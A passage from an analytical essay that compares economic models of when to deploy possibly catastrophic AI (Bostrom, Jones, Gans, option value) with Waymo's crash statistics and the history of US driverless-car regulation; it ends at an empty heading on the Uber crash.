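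In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) suggests that developers can also learn from a dangerous system once it exists but before they release it widely, by confining it, probing how it fails and raising its capabilities slowly. He also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability whose aims conflict with ours, would kill everyone. But even if everyone survived, people who had permanently lost control would have no second attempt.

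The no-second-attempt argument establishes that lessons from correctable systems might stop applying once a failure can't be corrected, but not that the first uncorrectable system would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that it would, but that conclusion also requires the premise that developers are very unlikely to get a system's aims right beforehand. Someone who rejects that premise still has to decide how much delay the remaining risk justifies.

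### What a year of delay would have to buy

RAND's formula counts the lives that a delay costs. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, the calculation needs something on the other side. Waiting pays when

$$\Delta p \times L > C,$$

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the delay brings, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the benefit forgone by waiting.

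As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that a year's delay costs one million lives because medical advances arrive later, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The break-even fall is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{8{,}000},$$

or 0.0125 of a percentage point. If the year brings the chance of catastrophe down from 5 percent to 4.98 percent, it was worth waiting, even at the price of a million lives.

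No one can measure a change that small. To tell a 5 percent risk from a 4.9875 percent risk by counting outcomes, researchers would need something like 48 million trials of each policy, and humanity gets at most one. Expert judgement can't detect the difference either, since the estimates of people who think carefully about the question differ by far more than 0.0125 of a percentage point. Tests on the system itself would also be fairly imprecise. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If someone thought a 10 percent risk and a 20 percent risk were equally likely, and the system then passed one test, they would put the chance of the lower figure at only 53 percent.

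The calculation is still useful, because the threshold is so low that the precise size of Δ*p* matters less than whether delay lowers the risk at all. Anyone who thinks a year of safety work would do any noticeable good should want to wait, but anyone who puts the total risk below 1 in 8,000 should not.

And it may not. If one company holds back a model while its rivals carry on, the world's risk may hardly change. Bostrom lists ways in which a wider pause could backfire:

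- Development could move to less scrupulous companies or secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends.
- A pause that comes too early, and seems to have been for nothing, could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

If delay *raised* the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 8,000, it would lead to an expected million deaths, on top of the million it already failed to prevent. Bostrom lists possibilities but gives no evidence of how likely each one is. He thinks a pause by the leading developer avoids many of them, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also thinks the leader is only a few months ahead.

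Estimates of how many lives a delay would lose deserve as much scrutiny as estimates of the risk. Suppose that the risk starts at 5 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains every year. If each year's delay loses a million lives, waiting stays worthwhile for about 35 years, until the risk is down to roughly 1 in 800. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom has in mind an AI that might prevent most of those deaths. If it would prevent all of them at once, the break-even fall in risk becomes about 1 in 130 per year. The first year of safety work would then save an expected 40 million lives but lose 62 million, so it would be better not to wait. With the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay can be 35 years or none, depending on a guess about how much AI can improve medicine.

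### The value of keeping options open

So far the calculation treats delay as a way of making AI safer. Delay can also be valuable because people learn during it and can then choose better. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher showed this for the decision to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, when better information might come later.

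Suppose, again with invented figures, that building a dam now brings a benefit of 10. In the next period, there is an 80 percent chance that it brings another 30, and a 20 percent chance that people discover the flooded valley was irreplaceable, which is a loss of 100.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 14 |
| Wait, then decide knowing nothing new | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 |
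| Wait, then build only if the news is good | 0.8 × 30 = 24 |

A planner who uses only today's averages will build now, because building is worth 14 and waiting is worth 4. If the planner expects to learn the answer, waiting is worth 24 and becomes the better choice. Economists call the 20 that learning adds to the value of waiting "quasi-option value". It disappears if nobody can learn anything in the meantime, so the OECD treats the chance to gather information as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

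An irreversible action can still be right. If building the dam now brought a benefit of 25 instead of 10, it would be right to build despite the risk. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) makes a distinction that is more important for AI, between information that arrives independently of development and information that only development can produce. Biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. When only development can produce the information, the case for *some* development is stronger. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the information comes, and the oil company needs only a few exploratory wells rather than a whole oilfield.

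The same distinction separates two economic models of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the harms as time passes, however widely it uses the technology, and that some industries may be unable to give the technology up once the harm is clear. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after discovering that pupils were learning less. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster. Once the potential damage is large, a more productive technology usually calls for slower adoption, because greater capability also makes the harmful uses worse.

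Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only through use. In his model, if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the damage if AI proves harmful, μ the probability that it will, and δ the weight on the second period. If people can withdraw AI after bad news, adopting it everywhere beats never adopting it when

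$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0.$$

With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the later period, full adoption is worthwhile even at a 35 percent chance of harm. It loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but the planner then learns whether the technology is harmful and keeps it only if it is not, which adds about 0.59 on average.

If nobody can reverse adoption, the same figures lead to different conclusions. At a 35 percent chance of harm, it is best not to adopt at all, and at 20 percent, it is best to begin with about 69 percent of the economy rather than all of it. Learning still has value, but one drawback is that people have to live with whatever they have already adopted.

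Gans gives the most careful defence of iterative deployment and also shows its limits. He is mostly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which societies have faced before in other forms. In his model, learning faster justifies a larger release, but that would be a reckless way to find out about a catastrophe. Even for ordinary harms, his practical advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is to run more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

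The option is also easier to keep with a hosted model than with open weights, which is why Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly release hosted models much more aggressively.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Some economists have asked how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year it is used, and asks how long people should keep using it.

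His answer depends on how much people value their lives relative to more consumption. A year of life in the United States is usually valued at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption rises towards ten.

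How long people should run the AI depends heavily on how fast this ratio rises. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (what economists call log utility), the ratio reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists often assume, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1, people shouldn't run the AI at all under either assumption. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the useful finding is how sensitive the answer is to them.

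In a second version, AI carries a single risk at the moment of adoption. Assuming that wellbeing has a ceiling, Jones finds that people should accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 percent, because people near the ceiling gain little from consuming more. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent, because longer life, unlike more income, is measured in the same units as the risk of death.

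Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code behind the results. The corrected version finds that some pauses are worthwhile. The results of such models can change easily, which is a reason for caution about any single number from them.

### Bostrom on deaths during delay

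Bostrom's argument centres on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, rather than never, therefore raises life expectancy if

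$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at the normal rate. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. On those assumptions, people should wait until the risk has come down to

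$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the risk at which to launch is about 19 percent. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore give no delay from a starting risk of 5 percent, eight months from 20 percent, and nine years from 50 percent. Accepting a 19 percent chance of killing everyone sounds extraordinary, and the figure is that high almost entirely because a successful launch is assumed to give people 1,400 more years. If it gave them 60 more years instead, the same formula would put the launch at a risk of about 6 percent.

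In a later model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can examine it. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerationism and finds that position "abhorrent", but the label fits the fast development better than the pause.

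### Why the answers differ

| Model | What AI brings if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, close to log utility | 10 percent growth | 35 percent |
| Jones, wellbeing with a ceiling | 10 percent growth | 4.9 percent |
| Jones, wellbeing with a ceiling | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 29 percent |
| Bostrom, existing people only | 60 years of remaining life instead of 40 | 33 percent |
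| Bostrom, existing people only | 1,400 years of remaining life instead of 40 | 97 percent |

Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their headline results suggest. When both assume a moderate gain in lifespan, they get limits of around 30 percent. Bostrom gets 97 percent by assuming that AI would almost abolish ageing, while Jones gets 4.9 percent by assuming that it would only make people richer. Neither has evidence about what a superintelligence would do for medicine, so a critic can reasonably challenge both on that point.

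Bostrom and Jones also count different people. Bostrom leaves out future generations and says that other factors also matter in deciding the best timing overall. If extinction also means the loss of everyone who might have lived later, *L* in the break-even formula becomes enormous and even a tiny fall in risk justifies a long wait. Bostrom made that argument in 2003. Jones does include people born later, but gives the future less weight. When he increases that weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90 percent if it also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

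Even someone who cares mainly about future generations has a reason not to wait forever to deploy advanced AI, since pandemics or nuclear war could end humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, but calls any such estimate very speculative.

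These models offer little support for iterative deployment itself. In Jones's model, nobody learns anything from using AI. In Bostrom's, safety improves through research and through tests on a system before its release. Both are net-benefit arguments, like the one for driverless cars, except that nobody has measured the baseline risk and nobody could undo a launch that went wrong. Bostrom considers delay more harmful than anyone else cited here does, but he would still often have developers study a finished system before releasing it.

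## Crash statistics: what a deployed fleet can show

Jones made up his risk figures because nobody had real ones. Data on driverless cars was also limited in 2016. Google, whose project later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million test miles, far too few to tell whether its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report published that year, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

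### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Suppose a fleet kills *F* people per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without killing anyone is (1 − *F*)*ⁿ*. In 2013, American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they were could still drive a long way without a death, by luck. To be 95 percent confident that a clean record is more than luck, researchers need that chance to fall to 5 percent:

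$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a death rate 20 percent below the human one. Detecting a 5 percent advantage would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. These distances made proof before release look impossible. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

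A car that is far safer than human drivers needs far fewer miles to show it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly matters for a 20 percent improvement, since the fleet would have about 100 deaths over those 11 billion miles, but it matters a great deal for a car that kills 80 percent fewer people. Using exact probabilities for small counts, there would be a better than four-in-five chance of showing that such a car is safer than human drivers within about 580 million miles.

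Injuries are also far more common than deaths, so a fleet would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show, with the same confidence, that it matches the human rate of reported injuries.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest published figures, as of late November 2026, run to the end of June. Of its 271.3 million rider-only miles, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and fewer than 9 million in Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

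| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |

A percentage based on only three crashes is uncertain. Allowing for chance, Waymo's long-run average over that distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes, though even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the benchmark.

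The results have also been steady. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes over the 220 million miles it had driven through March. After another 50 million miles, the reduction was 95 percent for serious crashes and still 82 percent for injury crashes.

Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and the benchmark predicts 404. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and the benchmark predicts 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can be hit from behind even when it stops properly.

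Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read the reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But Waymo wrote those reports, so its account affects judgements about blame more than it affects the crash counts.

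### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Nobody could simply look up the benchmark of 3.77. Waymo's researchers have to build it from police records and mileage data for comparable driving.

Comparisons between a driverless fleet and human drivers also have to count the same thing for both. In 2022, American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the lower number would make an average fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

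The next adjustment is for location. If *w* is the share of Waymo's miles in one part of a city, and *h* is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is the sum over all the parts:

$$\text{benchmark} = \sum_j w_j h_j.$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If a fleet drives three-quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 5 crashes per million miles, whatever the citywide average.

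The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. So Waymo's larger percentage reduction in San Francisco reflects a higher human crash rate there, not safer driving by its cars.

Finally, Waymo divides the human benchmark for injury crashes by 0.68 to allow for the 32 percent that go unreported, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74 percent lower than the human one. Waymo does not apply the correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

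Waymo puts 95 percent confidence intervals around its rates. Almost all the uncertainty in them comes from Waymo's small crash counts, because the human drivers covered billions of miles. The intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that a national estimate of unreported crashes is wrong for San Francisco. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data come only as yearly averages.

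### The choice of human driver

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo elsewhere uses a stricter standard, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's advantage would shrink but not disappear if the benchmark excluded crashes involving impaired or inattentive drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing alcohol involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. If the same shares apply to injury crashes and do not overlap, removing those crashes leaves a benchmark of about 1.75, and Waymo's rate is 62 percent below that. Police probably miss many cases of distraction, so the true advantage could be smaller. But it would disappear only if impaired and inattentive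 drivers accounted for more than four-fifths of all injury crashes.

Koopman and Widen also worry that a fleet might look good only because its cars are new and have automatic brakes. Waymo points to research with the insurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were almost the same when compared with human-driven cars of all ages, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

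### An independent check

Waymo employees wrote the papers that describe the method and published them in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation, but Waymo still chose what to compare.

The best outside test is *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, an institute funded by insurers. To account for unreported crashes, they removed trivial crashes from the driverless record rather than adding missing ones to the human record. They started with 1,692 federal reports covering mid-2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property, and events that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. That left 736. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and at least two of the three had to agree.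 Including doubtful cases, 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, the driverless fleet had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68 percent lower. The 95 percent interval is 60 to 75 percent lower.

The IIHS researchers found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure, though the underlying rates are very different. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.49 per million miles and the rate for Waymo's cars at 0.28, while Waymo puts them at 3.77 and 0.67. Getting nearly the same reduction from rates that differ by a factor of about two and a half is reassuring about the overall result, but less so about individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about five times the IIHS one, and IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes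 of all severities there.

The study has several other cautions:

- Waymo's cars had no one inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent.
- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8 percent of the human ones. Slower streets may explain part of the difference in severity.
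- For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19 percent *higher* than the human one. With only three such crashes, the true rate could be anything from about 60 percent lower to nearly four times as high.

Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo's cars in the places they studied. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles since those 50 million, and no outside group has checked the later miles in the same detail. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.

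### The count of deaths

The Texas law firm Reyes Law counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026, and says nobody has proved what caused them. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* that an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo.

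The total may already be out of date. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries.

The Dallas crash falls outside Waymo's published figures, which stop in June and don't cover that city. If it is one of the three, at most two fatal crashes occurred within the 271.3 million miles. At the national death rate, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance. IIHS data for city streets show 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's mileage. The IIHS figure is higher because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways.

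A fleet no safer than human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes, and would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. One fatal crash instead of two would easily meet that standard, so whether the result for deaths is significant could depend on a single crash, in which a speeding Tesla hit a stationary car. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result.

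The company's researchers instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that no human driver would have caused, because the simulation only included crashes that human drivers had.

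Waymo's record supports a firm conclusion that its cars reduce injuries, but only a hope that they reduce deaths. Deaths may not fall by the same 95 percent as serious crashes, because some of the worst crashes involve cars that are not at fault.

### Why anyone can make this comparison

Comparing the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers relies on conditions that are easy to overlook. Driving is a single task, and a mile driven by a program is broadly comparable to a mile driven by a person. The harm comes in events that people can count. Police have also recorded crashes for decades, so data on human drivers existed long before there were driverless cars to compare them with.

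Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, had been in 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police. They couldn't tell whether that record was good or bad because Cruise didn't publish how far those cars had driven. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. A company with a bad record has a reason not to, so Waymo's fleet, the only one with a measured crash rate, may well be safer than the others.

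Since 2021, by contrast, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which their automation was engaged, so the public does not have to rely on companies to disclose their failures voluntarily. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

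NHTSA designed the order to find defects, not to calculate crash rates, and for a few months in 2025 the form omitted the zip code. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

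Some harms don't involve a crash. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and The Verge Today (2026) points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Cars that stop in the road during a power failure don't appear there either, unless someone hits them. The crash rate measures crashes very well, but a fleet could lower it while still obstructing ambulances and other traffic.

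### Evidence that came after release

Advocates of early release were right that no company could have shown before release that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers. A regulator who insisted on such proof in 2016 would still be waiting. Waymo cites RAND's work on the harm caused by delay when it explains why it doesn't wait for perfection.

But the release that produced this evidence was small at first. In 2020, Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. After about two million miles, a fleet with Waymo's present injury rate would have a better than 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars could drive that far in about a month, so a small fleet is enough to produce the evidence.

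By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car only 10 percent safer, the kind RAND's permissive rule would have allowed, would need to drive about 148 million miles to show fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark. That is more than half the miles Waymo has driven. Showing fewer deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Waymo's advantage appeared quickly because it was large, but it would have taken years to tell whether a slightly safer car was safer at all.

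The crash record also can't show that Waymo's original decision to remove the human driver was sound. The company had to base that decision on simulations, supervised driving and engineering judgement. The results were good, but another company could have argued for early release just as confidently with a worse car, and the public would have learned it was worse from the injuries it caused.

Even now, the statistics are better at confirming past safety than at catching a new problem. Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its software, so good results from an old version can hide bad results from a newer one. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week and usually has about three injury crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have 15. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo could probably detect it from the injury count within a week, but detecting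 a doubling of the injury crash rate would take about a month. Serious crashes happen roughly once every five months, so at the present mileage Waymo could need more than four years to notice that their rate had doubled.

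## Industry history: what speed and caution did for driverless cars

Waymo built its record during a decade when companies took very different risks on public roads and Congress failed to pass a law governing them. Writers on AI draw conflicting lessons from those years. Some think hesitation led to avoidable deaths, some think regulators should have stepped in sooner, and some think Waymo won because it was careful.

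### The bills of 2017

In 2017, Congress considered two bills on driverless cars, the House's SELF DRIVE Act and the Senate's AV START Act. They would have overridden some state rules and made it easier to sell cars that don't meet federal design standards. Those standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal needs an exemption, and each manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, the original Senate bill would have raised that cap to 50,000 and eventually 100,000. The committee then settled on 15,000 in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 80,000 a year after that (Lowy, 2017). The House passed its bill unanimously, but the Senate never voted on AV START.

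Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who work on technology policy at free-market think tanks, think future textbooks will treat this as a mistake. In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), they count more than 278,000 American road deaths from 2018 to 2024 and argue that introducing driverless cars sooner and in more places would have saved many of those people. They concede that the bills wouldn't have prevented all the deaths, but write of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because of excessive hesitancy.

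The driverless cars that existed could have saved almost none of them. By June 2024, Waymo had driven about 22 million rider-only miles. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers covering that distance would have killed

$$22{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1.10}{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.24 \text{ people.}$$

The death rate was somewhat higher in most of those years, but not nearly high enough to bring the expected number of deaths over Waymo's mileage up to one. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars had driven roughly a millionth of that.

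A fairer estimate starts from what the bills would have allowed. Suppose AV START had become law at the start of 2018, and one manufacturer had put its full quota of cars on the road every January. It would have had 455,000 cars on the road by the end of 2024. If each drove 50,000 miles a year as a taxi, the fleet would have covered about 77 billion miles. Human drivers would have killed about 850 people over that distance. Cars 80 percent safer than human drivers would have prevented about 680 of those deaths, or a quarter of one percent of the 278,000. Cars from four such manufacturers would have prevented about one percent.

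Even that is far too generous. No company was running a commercial driverless service in 2018, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. Nobody had shown by then that the cars were safer than human drivers. Frazier and Thierer refer to "clear evidence" that they were safer at the time of the bills, but the good evidence comes from miles that Waymo drove years later.

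Supporters of early deployment could reply that fleets were small because law and hesitation kept them small. There is some support for this. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted only 347 imported automated vehicles. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that the first commercial exemption came only in July 2026, for Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA blamed a patchwork of regulation that "has stifled innovation for years".

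The deaths caused by a slow start may also come much later than the delay itself. In RAND's early-release scenario, automated vehicles eventually do 80 percent of the driving and are 90 percent safer. Shifting that whole path one year earlier would add one year at the final level, which would save 40,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 28,800 lives, given 40,000 baseline deaths a year. This is a much better argument than the count of deaths since 2018, provided that the bills would have brought mass adoption sooner.

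That is doubtful, because Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and pedals and so never needed the exemptions, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* points out. With no federal law in place, Waymo's total grew from 22 million miles to 271.3 million in two years. Local barriers may matter more. The newsletter Second Thoughts cites a Boston proposal that would effectively ban driverless cars, and considers the proposal unrelated to managing a rollout safely. But Frazier and Thierer themselves say the 2017 bills left plenty of room for state action.

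Uber's haste also helped to defeat the bills, so supporters of faster deployment have reason to regret it as well as the Senate's caution. The bills already faced objections from cities that disliked losing power over their roads, trial lawyers worried about forced arbitration, and Democrats worried about truck drivers' jobs. Then, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan*, which supported the bill, reported that the death made senators warier of going ahead.

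The bills would also have added some oversight. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017) shows that both required developers to report to the government on the safety of their systems. Because neither bill became law, such reports remained voluntary.

Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. They say that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". In 2017 there were hardly any real-world results for driverless cars, so their rule would have favoured small fleets that could produce some. Their argument about AI also lacks the numbers that make the argument about vehicles testable, because they don't estimate how many people state AI laws would harm by delaying useful models, or how many those laws might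 protect.

### Cummings on software errors

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, thought the industry needed more regulation. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that driverless cars and chatbots fail in similar ways because both make statistical guesses based on their training data.

She begins with the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The NHTSA report behind that figure treats the driver's error as the last event in a chain, which can also include bad lighting or poor road design. She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to find. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had detected the bus correctly, but the software discarded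 that reading and estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

Some of her claims no longer match the crash data. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but through June 2026 Waymo's cars had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as the benchmark predicts. Her figure also included crashes without injuries and other companies' cars, so it may have been right for the cars of 2023. But she used it as evidence that software errors could undo the promised safety gains, and that clearly hasn't happened at Waymo.

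Some of what she wrote about language models is also out of date. She said they couldn't learn about a new phenomenon until it appeared often enough in their training data, but a model with a web browser can look it up. She also contrasted a language model that "may give you nonsense" with a car that can kill you. This contrast understates what can go wrong now that AI agents act through people's accounts.

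Incidents in 2026 support her warning about unpredictable failures, because nobody could have predicted these particular mistakes from an average crash rate. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a Waymo that tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane in March, and another that drove into floodwater in April, which led to a recall of about 3,500 vehicles. In July, Zoox recalled its entire fleet of 105 after one vehicle struggled in heavy smoke.

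Cummings also warned about effects on the whole road system, such as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the operations centre and trapped another driver among them. Similar trouble continues at Waymo. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the company came under public scrutiny after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut.

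She had urged the Senate to regulate AI in vehicles in 2016. Ten years later, the government is still working on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo built a good safety record without them, so the lack of federal rules didn't prevent a careful company from operating safely, but it left the public dependent on each company's own standards.

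### The Uber crash

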